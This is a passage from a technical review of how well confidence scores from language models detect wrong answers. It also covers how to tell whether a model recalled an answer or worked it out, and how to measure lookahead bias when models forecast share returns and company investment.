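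*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared three of the alternatives on 50 hard science questions from GPQA, using GPT-4.1-mini. Agreement had the highest rank correlation with correctness, at 0.31, followed by declared confidence at 0.21 and P(True) at 0.19. But declared confidence gave the best tradeoff between errors and coverage. With only 50 questions, all these differences were within the margin of error. On AIME problems, the study's program could read a declared confidence in only 3 of 50 cases.

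P(True) isn't an independent check, because the model that judges the answer has the same knowledge and makes the same mistakes as the model that gave it. The model also tends to favour answers presented as its own, as an earlier section described.

### Classifiers trained on activations

A classifier trained on graded answers can learn which patterns in a model's activations accompany correct answers. It can use information that the token probabilities don't reflect, and once trained it takes very little compute to run.

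*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) compared several confidence scores for Gemma 3 4B. Declared confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, barely better than chance, because the model gave the highest rating to 97.7% of its answers. Entropy scored 0.701. Linear probes ranged from 0.619 to 0.837, depending on the layer and token, and the best used a middle layer at the last token of the answer. The paper also reports an AUROC of 0.999 for agreement over ten samples, but that figure appears to be based on how many samples were correct. Counting those requires knowing the correct answer, so the comparison isn't fair.

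Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on six models' activations to predict whether an answer was right, with about 75% accuracy. *LLM Microscope*, their paper, describes asking a model to state its confidence as barely better than always predicting the more common result. That is true for Llama 2 7B on TriviaQA, where stated confidence was 63% accurate and the baseline 62%, but not for Qwen 2.5 7B, where the figures were 73% and 57%. For Llama 3 8B, stated confidence was slightly more accurate than the best classifier, at 78.9% against 78.2%.

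Classifiers don't always need much training data. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) answers its own question with "Mostly Not", but it reports an AUROC of 0.693 for a direction calculated from only fifty labelled examples, well above the result for log-probabilities.

Classifiers are less reliable on new kinds of questions. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites earlier work in which signals of truthfulness in activations generalised poorly from one dataset to another. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) found that, on factual questions, a linear probe on reasoning models was far better calibrated than the models' stated confidence. On mathematics problems, the probe still ranked answers usefully, but its probabilities were no longer accurate. The researchers also trained models to state the probe's scores, so that users could see them without access to the activations.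 Neither the probe nor the trained models detected wrong answers that the model gave consistently.

Like token probabilities, a classifier can do well just by recognising hard questions. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) checks for this by comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question, so that difficulty is the same for both. Early in the reasoning, activations predicted correctness across different questions only slightly better than question difficulty alone, but they still distinguished right from wrong answers to the same question. More papers should report this check, because a score that only reflects difficulty doesn't help a user who already knows the question is hard.

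### Scoring the question before the answer

Some scores can be computed before the model answers. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on a model's activations just after it had read a question. Probes trained on trivia predicted whether the model's answer would be right, including on other sets of knowledge questions. They did better than asking the model to predict its own success.

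*Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* uses a method that requires no training. It asks the model whether it can answer a question accurately, tells it to reply only "Yes" or "No", and calculates the probability of "Yes" at the last token. It also calculates this probability from earlier layers and tokens, then takes a weighted average. A layer or token that is d places from the last has a weight proportional to exp(−d²), so the last layer gets about 72% of the weight, the one before it 27%, and the rest about 1%. The paper calls this average Internal Confidence.

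Across three datasets, the score's average AUROC was 0.60 for Phi-3.8B, 0.64 for Llama-8B and 0.67 for Qwen-14B. Its rankings are weak, but it is very fast to compute. For Qwen-14B on school mathematics problems, the table compares it with scores that need an answer.

| Score | AUROC | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.685 | 25.1 |
| Query-level score | 0.668 | 0.3 |
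| Perplexity | 0.655 | 9.8 |
| P(True) | 0.652 | 22.3 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.600 | 151.8 |

The paper calls its own score the best in this comparison, although sequence probability did slightly better. The reported times are probably rough, since sequence probability and perplexity both need only one answer and its token probabilities. But the gap between 0.3 seconds and the other times is large enough to matter.

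A query-level score is most useful for deciding how to handle a question. A system can answer directly when the score is high, and look up information or pass the question to a larger model when it is low. The score can't replace checking the answer, because it is the same for every answer to a question, right or wrong.

### Could any of these methods detect recall?

Agreement across samples can't, on its own, distinguish an answer the model recalled from one it worked out. A model that memorized from its training text that a share index rose on a certain day might answer "up" in all ten runs. It might also work out that 17 × 24 is 408 in all ten runs. Semantic entropy is zero in both cases.

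Declared confidence and P(True) concern whether an answer is right. Recalled answers often are right and should then score high, so a high score doesn't rule out recall. A user could ask the model whether it remembered the answer, but the reply would be more generated text, and nothing in the method ensures that it describes how the model produced the answer. A query-level score has a similar limit, because it should be high whether the model can remember the answer or work it out.

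Of these methods, only a classifier on activations could be built to detect recall, because two answers with the same token probability can come from different activations. It would have to be trained on examples labelled as recalled or worked out. The classifiers described here were trained on answers labelled right or wrong, so their training did not require them to distinguish a remembered right answer from a calculated one.

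Liu and colleagues use one measure that comes closer, the parametric knowledge score. It compares the model's token probabilities before and after each feedforward layer, a part of the network that researchers associate with stored knowledge. A large change suggests that the answer draws heavily on what the model learned in training. The score still wouldn't distinguish remembering that a share price rose on a particular day from knowing that share prices usually rise after good news, since the model learned both in training.

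## Can the score tell a recalled answer from one the model worked out?

A token probability alone cannot show whether a model recalled an answer or worked it out, because either can bring the probability close to 1. Several experiments have found that recall tends to raise confidence. But models are also confident about many answers they have never seen, so a high score is weak evidence of recall.

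### Two routes to a high probability

Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024) point out in *LogProber* that training a model on a question followed by its answer makes that answer more probable after that question. They trained Llama 1 7B on seven newly written puzzles and their answers, showing it each puzzle 30 times among 52,000 ordinary examples. Its accuracy on the puzzles became very high, but training on the puzzles without the answers didn't improve it.

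Recall and successful inference both raise an answer's probability, and the number alone doesn't show how much each contributed. Yax and colleagues give the example of asking for the next character in 17817817817817817. Many models assign "8" a very high probability because the pattern is in the prompt, although their training text is very unlikely to have contained this question.

The LogProber paper tested CDD, an existing method that treats very similar sampled answers as a sign of contamination. The researchers trained a Qwen2.5 model on 100 questions from the MMLU test and held back another 100. CDD flagged both sets as contaminated, and did the same for a control model trained on neither, probably because Qwen2.5 is good at MMLU and answers it confidently. However, Qwen2.5 came out after MMLU, so it may have seen some of the questions before the experiment. The paper's own method, LogProber,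 examines the probability of the question instead of the answer.

Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026) make a related point with Bayes' rule in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*:

P(answer | prompt) = P(answer) × P(prompt | answer) / P(prompt)

A model can give an answer a high probability because the answer is common everywhere, or because it is closely tied to the prompt. For example, a model may complete "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe" only because that is a common placeholder name. One test therefore counts a passage as memorised only if its ending has a high probability after its own beginning and a much lower one after randomly chosen text. With the largest OPT and Llama models tested, 55% to 90% of the passages that a simple probability threshold would label memorised failed this test.

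The stricter test removes common phrases but not worked-out answers. Suppose a model gives "408" a probability of 0.98 after "17 × 24 =" and 0.0001 after random text. The ratio is 9,800, even if the model did the multiplication. The test can also miss recall when there are few possible answers. If a model usually gives "up" a probability of 0.5, the ratio can't exceed 2, even when the model recalls that a share rose.

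### Recalled or worked out, right or wrong

A recalled answer can be right or wrong, and so can a worked-out one, which gives four cases. In a well-known puzzle that illustrates them, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together and the bat costs £1.00 more than the ball, so the ball costs 5p. Yax and colleagues used new puzzles, including one with the same structure in which a scarf and a hat cost €220 together and the scarf costs €210 more than the hat.

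| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled | The model gives the familiar "5p" for the bat and ball | The user changes the difference to 90p, and the model still answers "5p" instead of 10p |
| Worked out | The model halves the difference between €220 and €210 and answers "€5" for the hat | The model subtracts €210 from €220 and answers "€10" |

Any of these answers could have a probability of 0.98, and calibration and AUROC take account only of the columns.

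A common test for memorisation looks for answers that are recalled but wrong. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) explains that a small edit that changes a question's meaning should change a worked-out answer, while a memorised answer may stay the same. But an answer that fails to reflect the edit doesn't prove recall. In *Load-Bearing Context* (2026), three leading models sometimes gave answers to altered linguistics puzzles that the altered text could not support. The models may have memorised the published solutions or filled the gaps with patterns from widely spoken languages, and the study doesn't separate these explanations.

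The distinction between the rows can also be unclear. *Guess or Recall?* (Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier, 2025) studies passages of training text for which the Pythia models, given 32 tokens, reproduce the next 32 exactly. For many of these passages, most of the ending could be inferred from the beginning, for instance because the text repeats itself. Dentan and colleagues call these passages guessed and the rest recalled.

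They then trained image-recognition networks to sort passages into guessed, recalled and not memorised, using only the models' attention patterns. The networks achieved an F1 score of at least 89% for every group. The models relied more on the lower layers for guessed passages, and more on links between neighbouring tokens in the upper layers for recalled ones. Their internal activity therefore differed between the two groups, even though every token of the ending was the model's most probable choice in both.

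### How probable are memorised tokens?

*Detecting Memorization in Large Language Models* (Slonski, 2024) uses the small model Pythia 1B to examine famous speeches, Bible passages, licences and similar texts. In fully memorised text, the model gives most tokens a probability close to 100%. For example, in the phrase "from the information which you provide", it might give "provide" nearly 100% if it has fully memorised the passage, but 80% if it has only partly memorised it, with 10% going to "supply".

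This evidence is partly circular, because Slonski identified memorised passages by the model's high confidence in the correct tokens. The study therefore can't show how often memorised text gets a high probability. Slonski also notes that common phrases and predictable patterns can produce similarly high probabilities without memorisation.

Memorised text can have moderate probabilities too, so a fairly low score doesn't rule out recall. Over the first 20 usable tokens of the memorised speeches, the average log loss was 0.15, or a typical token probability of 0.86. When Slonski put the speeches in the middle of an unrelated book, the loss rose to 0.66, or a typical probability of 0.52. A classifier trained on the model's activations still rated them about 90 out of 100 for memorisation, so the activations contained evidence of memorisation that the probabilities no longer showed clearly.

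Memorisation can also make a model overconfident. *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) compared a normally trained model with one whose extra training continued until it memorised too much. The second model was clearly more overconfident, and most of its predictions had an average token probability above 0.9.

To judge whether a probability is high enough to indicate memorisation, researchers need to know what probability the model gives to similar text it has never seen. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public. The researchers gave the model the first 50 tokens of 10,000 Wikipedia passages, half from its training data and half from entries dated after its training cutoff, and counted how often its most probable continuation matched the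 real one exactly.

| Length of the ending | In the training data | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

The model reproduced ten-token endings of unseen passages about 24% as often as those of training passages. Without the unseen passages for comparison, all of the 7.54% would have looked like memorisation. The fifty-token results are much stronger evidence of memorisation. The 0.04% for unseen passages reflects a single match (the calculation adds one to the count), and that passage turned out to contain text from the training data.

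The probability needed to indicate memorisation also depends heavily on length. To keep false alarms to about 0.1%, a ten-token ending needed a probability above 0.95. A fifty-token ending needed only about 0.000009, because the model almost never assigns even that much to an unseen text of that length. Models often assign a probability of 0.99 or more to new one-token answers, so for these there may be no threshold that separates recalled answers from new ones.

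Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) found that the number of copies in the training data matters too. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* uses pairs of Hubble models that were trained identically, except that one model's training data also included questions from several tests, each repeated between 1 and 256 times. Wei and colleagues tried to pick out these questions by the average log-probability of all the tokens in the question and answer. On MMLU, the AUROC was 0.53 for questions that appeared once, 0.72 for those that appeared 16 times and 1.00 for those that appeared 64 times or more. A score based on the whole text can therefore reveal heavy repetition but barely detects a single copy, and a score based on an answer letter alone has far less text to draw on.

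### Asking GPT-4o for past returns

Chen and colleagues tested the link between recall and inner confidence directly. They asked GPT-4o for the daily returns of eleven major share indices on dates between 2018 and 2023, before its training cutoff. The prompt gave only the name of the index and the date, and told the model to answer with only a number. (Gao and colleagues' lookahead propensity, which the next section covers, comes from a similar question.)

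The prompt contains almost no information that would help the model work out the answer. If an index usually moves by less than 1% a day, its daily percentage return has about 200 plausible values at two decimal places, so a guess would rarely be exactly right. A near-exact answer is therefore very likely recalled.

Chen and colleagues sorted the answers by their error relative to the index's usual daily move. Inner confidence averaged more than 0.45 for the near-exact answers and about 0.25 for the inaccurate ones, out of a maximum of 0.5. Distance from one half is a flawed score for a question with so many possible answers, but the gap is still good evidence that GPT-4o is more confident when it recalls a return.

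They conclude that unusually high inner confidence can help diagnose recall in other tasks. But the experiment measured how confident the model is when it recalls an answer, and a diagnosis requires knowing how often a confident answer is a recalled one. The two can be very different, just as most people with a fever don't have measles even though nearly everyone with measles has a fever.

Memory is almost the only possible source of justified confidence on the index question, but a news item gives the model something to reason from. GPT-4o's inner confidence averaged about 0.48, on a scale ending at 0.5, for news published after its training cutoff, so more than half of the items must have scored above 0.45. The model could not have read about the outcomes, so a rule that treated scores above 0.45 as signs of recall would have been wrong about all of those items.

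Chen and colleagues also compared GPT-4o's inner confidence on news from the year before its training cutoff and the year after. They would have expected higher confidence on the earlier news if the model had relied heavily on remembered share prices. Confidence was slightly higher on the later news, but the difference was not statistically significant. The pattern was similar for the largest companies and those with the most news coverage, which were more likely to appear in the training data.

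They interpret this as a sign that recall is a small problem for daily news about individual companies. That may be true, but the comparison can't show it. When average confidence is already 0.48, recall can raise it by at most 0.02, so even frequent recall might be hard to detect.

### How many confident answers are recalled?

Whether the score can separate recalled answers from worked-out ones depends on how often the model is confident without recall and on how many of the answers it recalls. Suppose a model is highly confident on 90% of the questions whose answers it recalls and on 50% of new ones. Suppose also that its confident answers are right 98% of the time when recalled and 70% of the time otherwise. The table shows the results for three tests of 1,000 questions each.

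| Questions remembered | Confident and recalled | Confident and not recalled | Share of confident answers recalled | Accuracy of confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 250 | 64% | 88% |
| 100 | 90 | 450 | 17% | 75% |
| 0 | 0 | 500 | 0% | 70% |

The model behaves the same way in every row, and only the mix of questions changes. High confidence is 1.8 times as common for remembered questions as for new ones (90% divided by 50%), so it multiplies the odds of recall by 1.8. If half the questions are remembered, a high-confidence answer has a 64% chance of being recalled (the odds rise from 1:1 to 1.8:1). If a tenth are, the chance is 17% (the odds rise from 1:9 to 1:5).

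High confidence would be a better sign of recall if the model were rarely confident about new questions. If it were confident on only 5% of them, 95% of the confident answers in the first test would be recalled, and 67% in the second. This is probably close to what happens when the model is asked for index returns without context, but not when it classifies news.

A developer who sees only the first test would expect 88% of confident answers to new questions to be right, but only 70% would be. Recalibrating on the first test would leave this gap, because it would match the scores to that 88%.

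A stricter threshold wouldn't necessarily help. Suppose it accepts 80% of the remembered questions and 20% of the new ones, and 75% of the accepted answers to new questions are right. Accuracy on the first test rises from 88% to 93%, but the gap between that and accuracy on new questions is still 18 points, and recalled answers now make up 80% of those accepted.

### When recall matters

Recall is harmless, and often what a user wants, when the question is about an established fact. Someone who asks for the capital of Australia needs the right city, and the model has no better way to find it than recall. For such questions, the score is useful if remembered facts with high scores are usually right. Yax and colleagues distinguish tests of knowledge from tests of whether a model can solve a type of problem, which are valid only if the model hasn't trained on the test questions.

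Recall misleads when someone uses old questions to estimate performance on new ones. Wei and colleagues point out that a right answer to a contaminated question raises two issues: whether the model memorised it, and what the model would have answered otherwise. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) combines them in a single measure:

memorisation = performance after training with the item − performance after training without it

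If models answer a question correctly 95% of the time after seeing it in training and 40% of the time otherwise, the difference is 55 percentage points. If the second figure is 93%, the difference is 2 points, and seeing the question hardly matters for accuracy. The probability one model assigns to its answer isn't enough to make this comparison, because that model was trained either with the question or without it.

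Wei and colleagues used the paired Hubble models to simulate tests of 500 MMLU questions. One model had trained on 30% of the questions and its twin on none. When the first model had seen each of those questions once, its score typically differed by 1.8 percentage points from what its twin's accuracy implied. When it had seen each one 64 or 256 times, the difference was 13.1 points.

The difficulty of the contaminated questions mattered even more. With many copies, the error was only 0.5 points when the twin found the questions easy, since the model would have got most of them right anyway, but 29.2 points when the twin found them hard. Contaminating 30% of a test can add at most 30 points to the score, so the model must have gone from getting nearly all of the hard questions wrong to getting nearly all of them right.

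Memorising test questions also did little to help a model answer others. In *Hubble* (2025), which introduced these models, a single copy of a question in the training data was enough to raise accuracy on three of the tests. Accuracy on unseen questions from the same tests mostly did not improve, and on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, it fell.

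## What happens when a model forecasts events it has already read about?

Researchers often test a model's forecasts on past events because testing them on future ones means waiting. This creates a risk of lookahead bias, the error of crediting a model with foresight when its training data contained the outcome.

Gao and colleagues use Kodak, the American photography company, to illustrate the problem. On July 28, 2020, Kodak announced a $765 million government loan to make ingredients for COVID-19 drugs. Its shares rose about 318% the next day, and the press covered the story for months. When the researchers gave Llama-3.3-70B a headline about the loan, it classified the news as good for the share price and stated its confidence as 1.0. Any reader of the headline could have given the same answer, so it doesn't show whether the model used its memory.

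They then asked whether Kodak's closing price had gone up or down on July 29, 2020. The prompt gave the company's name, its ticker symbol and the date, but no news, and allowed the answer "unknown". The model gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999. The prompt contained almost nothing to reason from, so the model very probably learned the outcome in training. But it is much harder to show that the model uses that memory when it classifies a headline.

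### Measuring recall with a separate question

Gao and colleagues turn the question about the date into a score called lookahead propensity (LAP):

LAP = p(up) + p(down)

LAP is close to 1 when the model names a direction and close to 0 when it answers "unknown". It doesn't depend on which direction is more probable. If "up" has a probability of 0.50, "down" 0.45 and "unknown" 0.05, LAP is 0.95 even though the two directions are almost equally probable. The difference p(up) − p(down), here 0.05, measures the recalled direction.

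The December 2025 version of the paper used the same name for a different measure, which *Look-Ahead-Bench* (Benhenda, 2026) describes as an estimate, based on token probabilities, of how familiar a model is with its training data. Values from that version can't be compared with those in the June 2026 version, which uses the definition above.

The researchers collected 91,357 Bloomberg headlines about 1,587 companies from 2012 to 2023, and asked the recall question about the trading day after each one. LAP averaged 0.414, but few values were near the average. For about 42% of the headlines, the model gave nearly all the probability to "unknown", and for about 23%, LAP was at least 0.95. On 7,806 recall questions about dates in 2024, after Llama's training cutoff of December 2023, LAP stayed below 0.0001.

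Much of the decline came before the cutoff, however. In the conference slides *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) report an average LAP of 0.88 for 2020, 0.39 for 2021, 0.18 for 2022 and 0.016 for 2023. This pattern is consistent with memory, because people keep writing about an event for years, so the training data contained less text about recent events. But post-training may also have taught the model to answer "unknown" about recent dates, whether or not it had read about them.

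A high LAP means that the model readily names a direction, not that the direction is correct. A regression (a formula fitted to the data) was used to predict the next day's return from p(up) − p(down), after adjusting for each company's and each day's average return. The coefficient was 0.264 percentage points, with a t-statistic of 3.53. Moving from a certain "down" to a certain "up" raises p(up) − p(down) by two, so it predicts a return about half a percentage point higher. That difference is small for shares that moved by roughly 2.6% or more on a fifth of the days. A model that reliably remembered the direction would have shown a much larger difference, so many of the directions it names must be wrong.

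### Do forecasts work better where LAP is high?

To test whether memory affects the forecasts, Gao and colleagues coded "good" as +1, "neutral" as 0 and "bad" as −1, and fitted this regression with the same adjustments for company and day:

return = b₁ × forecast + b₂ × LAP + b₃ × (forecast × LAP) + error

The effect of the forecast is b₁ + b₃ × LAP. If the interaction coefficient b₃ is positive, the forecast predicts returns more strongly where LAP is higher, as expected if remembered outcomes influence the forecasts.

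The estimates were 0.141 for b₁ and 0.162 for b₃, the interaction coefficient, which had a t-statistic of 3.64. A "good" headline therefore predicted a higher return than a "neutral" one, by 0.141 percentage points where LAP was 0 and 0.303 points where LAP was 1. At the average LAP, the difference was about 0.208 points, of which the interaction accounted for 0.067, or roughly a third.

The table compares these years with 2024, when the model could not have read about the outcomes.

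| | 2012–2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Headlines | 91,357 | 7,568 |
| Average LAP | 0.414 | 0.000007 |
| Average inner confidence | 0.986 | 0.986 |
| Effect of the forecast, without LAP in the regression | 0.209 (t = 12.18) | 0.436 (t = 6.47) |
| Interaction of forecast and LAP | 0.162 (t = 3.64) | Not significant (t = 1.06) |

The forecast still predicted returns after the cutoff, so the model can extract useful information from news without remembering what followed. The portfolios that Chen and colleagues built from GPT-4o's classifications of post-cutoff news also support this conclusion. The effect was larger in 2024 than before, but one year is too little evidence that memory makes forecasts worse, because prices react more strongly to news in some years than in others.

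Gao and colleagues treat the loss of significance in 2024 as confirmation that the interaction came from memory, but it is weaker evidence for this than the t-statistics suggest. The interaction coefficient for 2024 was very large (10,172) because LAP hardly varied. Multiplying it by LAP's standard deviation of 0.0000057 gives an effect of 0.058 percentage points per standard deviation, close to the 0.067 found before the cutoff. The 2024 sample is a twelfth the size of the pre-cutoff sample, too small to distinguish such an effect from zero.

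If LAP measured only memory, such tiny differences in 2024 should have had no effect. The similarity may be a coincidence, but the test can't rule out that LAP partly measures something that continued after the cutoff. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) argue more generally in *The Memorization Problem* that a small post-cutoff sample can't reliably separate forecasting skill from undetected memorisation.

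### LAP and inner confidence

Inner confidence is the probability of the label the model chose in response to the headline prompt, whereas LAP comes from the recall question. Gao and colleagues tested whether the two measures contain the same information by adding inner confidence, and its product with the forecast, to the regression.

Both interactions were significant. The coefficient was 0.163 for LAP (t = 3.64) and 0.605 for inner confidence (t = 2.81). The fitted formula gives these effects of the forecast on the next day's return, in percentage points:

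| | LAP of 0 | LAP of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Inner confidence of 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Inner confidence of 1 | 0.15 | 0.31 |

A forecast with an inner confidence of 1 can belong to either column, and a user can't tell which from the confidence score. On average, forecasts in the right-hand column predict returns about twice as strongly as those in the left-hand column.

The joint test shows that each score adds information the other lacks, but the two could still be correlated. Past grades and hours of study can both help predict an exam result even if students with good grades also study more. The scores' coefficients hardly changed when both were in the regression (from 0.162 to 0.163 for LAP, and from 0.602 to 0.605 for inner confidence), which is better evidence that the scores overlap little. But about 90% of the inner confidence scores were at least 0.987, which left little variation for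 LAP to be correlated with.

Average LAP fell from 0.414 before the cutoff to almost zero after it, while inner confidence averaged 0.986 in both periods, with the same standard deviation. Monitoring inner confidence alone would therefore have shown no sign of the cutoff.

Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4o's average inner confidence didn't change significantly at its cutoff either. That is compatible with the signs of lookahead bias in Llama's forecasts, because average confidence can stay the same when the reason for it changes. Suppose a model recalls the outcome for 40% of the headlines from before its cutoff and for none from after it. If it gives its chosen label a probability of 0.99 whether or not it recalls the outcome, its average confidence is 0.99 in both periods.

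The studies used different news, and Chen and colleagues offered two labels instead of three. GPT-4o may also have relied on memory less than Llama did. It recalled some past index returns, but that doesn't show how much it used such memories when reading the news.

### A second test, on company investment

Gao and colleagues repeated the test with earnings calls, in which managers discuss their company's results with investors. Llama read the first 1,000 words of each of 106,994 transcripts from 2006 to 2020 and predicted whether the company would increase or decrease its capital expenditure (spending on assets such as buildings and equipment). The researchers coded Llama's five possible answers from −1 to +1 and compared them with capital expenditure two quarters later, as a percentage of the company's assets.

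The recall question was only whether spending had risen or fallen in that later quarter. For Amazon in the third quarter of 2020, the model gave "up" a probability of about 0.97. Amazon's spending had risen, from 5.5% to 9.0% of its assets.

The interaction was positive again (0.512), but only just significant at the usual threshold (t = 2.01). When both interactions were included, the inner confidence interaction was also significant (0.314, t = 2.24), and the LAP interaction was 0.506 (t = 1.99). After the cutoff, the forecast still predicted spending, but the LAP interaction was no longer significant.

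Memory seems to matter less here than in the headline test. LAP averaged only 0.028, and 96% of the values were below 0.2, so the result depends on a small minority of cases. Gao and colleagues report that a rise of one standard deviation in LAP increases the forecast's effect by about 12%. But at the average LAP, the interaction accounts for less than 3% of the effect.

Memory does not easily explain one post-cutoff result. The recalled direction, p(up) − p(down), still predicted spending (t-statistic 2.98), although its values were around one ten-millionth. Since the model had never read about these quarters, the tiny differences must reflect something else about the companies, perhaps that some are known for heavy investment. The regression adjusted for industry but not for individual companies, so lasting differences between companies could affect the result.

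### Objections to the test

In *Discussion of A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, presented at a finance conference in May 2026, Jingyu He calls the cutoff evidence persuasive but disputes how directly LAP measures contamination of the forecast, because LAP and the forecast come from different prompts. A model may remember what Kodak's shares did, and so have a high LAP, yet still judge the headline without relying on that memory. A headline can also trigger a memory that a bare date does not, so LAP can be low even when the forecast is contaminated.

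He also suggests testing directly whether the model's memory affects its forecast. A researcher could run each headline with and without the company's identity and see whether including it moves the forecast toward the direction the model recalls.

Another objection is that LAP may measure how prominent an event was. LAP tends to be high for the companies and periods that attract the most attention, and forecasts may work differently in those cases for reasons unrelated to memory.

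This objection is stronger because the forecast can only be −1, 0 or +1, so its coefficient measures how far prices move after good or bad news. If all news moves prices twice as far in a turbulent year, the coefficient doubles even if the model recalls nothing. LAP peaked in 2020, a year of extreme market swings, so this alone could produce a positive interaction. Adjusting for company and date doesn't prevent this, because it removes differences in average returns but not in how strongly prices react to news.

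Comparing headlines about similar companies and events would help. So would recalculating LAP with the wrong date or company, as He proposes. If the recalculated LAP produced the same interaction, the cause would be general attention, not memory of that day.

He's remaining objection is mathematical. The version He discussed treated a positive interaction as equivalent to contamination, and He showed that its proof was faulty and that a perfectly contaminated forecast can have an interaction of zero. In the June version, a positive interaction is evidence of contamination only under stated assumptions:

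- LAP is unrelated both to the predictable part of the outcome and to the surprise.
- Surprises average zero and are equally variable at every level of LAP.
- The surprise never leaks into the forecast completely.
- The forecast's slope never falls as LAP rises.

The swings of 2020 make the assumption of equal variability doubtful. The last two are there because of the perfectly contaminated case.

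### How strong recall can escape the test

Suppose an outcome Y is the sum of a part m that a good reader of the news could predict and a surprise e. A contaminated forecast F contains m and a fraction x of the surprise:

Y = m + e

F = m + x·e

The leakage x is 0 if nothing from memory enters the forecast and 1 if everything does. Gao and colleagues write it as the product of how much of the outcome the model has memorised and how much of that memory reaches the forecast.

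The slope of a regression of Y on F is their covariance divided by the variance of F. If m and e are uncorrelated and have variances Vₘ and Vₑ:

slope = (Vₘ + x·Vₑ) / (Vₘ + x²·Vₑ)

Dividing the top and bottom by Vₘ, and writing r for the ratio of unpredictable to predictable variance, Vₑ/Vₘ, gives:

slope = (1 + r·x) / (1 + r·x²)

The table shows the slope when the predictable part is a quarter of the total variance (r = 3) and when it is 1% (r = 99). The second case is more realistic for daily share prices. The last column shows the forecast's average squared error, (1 − x)²·Vₑ, as a fraction of its value without leakage.

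| Leakage x | Slope, r = 3 | Slope, r = 99 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 0.10 | 1.26 | 5.48 | 81% |
| 0.25 | 1.47 | 3.58 | 56% |
| 0.50 | 1.43 | 1.96 | 25% |
| 0.75 | 1.21 | 1.33 | 6% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0% |

The forecast F becomes steadily more accurate as more of the outcome Y leaks into it, but the slope from regressing Y on F rises above 1 and then returns to 1. With a little leakage, the forecast contains a scaled-down copy of the surprise, so a slope above 1 is needed to match the outcome. With full leakage, the forecast contains the whole surprise, so F equals Y and the slope is exactly 1.

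If half the forecasts had no leakage and the other half were perfect recollections, both halves would have a slope of 1 and the interaction would be zero. The interaction could even be negative. For example, with r = 99, the slope falls from 5.48 to 1.33 as leakage rises from 0.10 to 0.75.

The slope is highest at x = 1/(1 + √(1 + r)), which is 0.33 for r = 3 and 0.09 for r = 99. The assumption that the slope never falls is therefore a strong one when outcomes are hard to predict. Gao and colleagues suggest checking it by estimating the slope separately for groups of cases with similar LAP.

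This blind spot matters most when a model forecasts a number, such as next quarter's growth rate, and less when it labels headlines "good" or "bad". With perfect recall, the model would label every rise +1 and every fall −1, and the slope would be about the average size of a daily price move. That average must be at least 0.8%, given the distribution of returns that Gao and colleagues report. Their fitted effect at a LAP of 1 was 0.303, so complete recall would probably have been noticeable, and the headline forecasts appear to fall far short of it.

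### Telling the model to forget, or hiding the names

One possible remedy is to tell the model to ignore later events. Lopez-Lira and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o, whose training cutoff was October 2023. They asked for US economic growth in each quarter from 1990 to 2023 and told the model to use no information from after 2010. They put this instruction in the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions), in the user's message, or in both. The table shows the results for 2011 onward. An answer counts as right if it is on the correct side of 2.5% growth.

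| Place of the instruction | Answers | Refusals | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 50 | 1 | 98% |
| User's message | 18 | 32 | 67% |
| Both | 13 | 38 | 69% |

The instruction made no visible difference when it was in the system prompt. When it was in the user's message, it led to many refusals and less accurate answers, but this doesn't show that the model had stopped using its memory, because it may have been imitating a forecaster who didn't know the outcome. Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that the answers alone aren't enough to tell these possibilities apart, so even a poor forecast isn't evidence that the instruction worked.

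They also asked for daily closing levels of the S&P 500 and told the model to use no knowledge from after the previous day. Its average error was 0.81%, compared with 0.61% without the instruction. For dates after the real cutoff, the error was about 17%.

Masking, another common remedy, removes details that could trigger recall. Lopez-Lira and colleagues masked the names, numbers, places and dates in the opening statements of earnings calls and asked GPT-4o to identify the company. It was right for 66% of the calls by large companies and 31% of those by small ones, and it identified Apple, Meta and Microsoft every time. It also correctly named the furniture company Ethan Allen and the first quarter of 2018 from a masked statement that mentioned a retail network, design centers and a large order with delayed shipments.

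Masking worked better on short texts. Given a month of masked headlines about a company in the largest tenth by size, the model named the company 56% of the time. Given a single headline, it was right 7.5% of the time, barely better than the 7.0% it would get by always naming the company with the most headlines.

A model can identify a company without remembering what happened to it. GPT-4o also identified 29% of the companies from groups of masked headlines published after its cutoff, compared with 21% for earlier headlines, presumably by using general knowledge of what each company does. But once the model has identified the company, masking no longer protects against recall. Even if it fails to identify the company, a different prompt might retrieve the memory. Lopez-Lira and colleagues therefore treat every recall test as a lower bound on what a model has memorised, and a low LAP needs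 the same caution.

A change in performance after masking is also hard to interpret. Lopez-Lira and colleagues cite work by Glasserman and Lin in which removing company names from the headlines improved forecasts for the training period. General knowledge about the companies had apparently interfered with the forecasts more than remembered outcomes had helped them.

### Subtracting the memory

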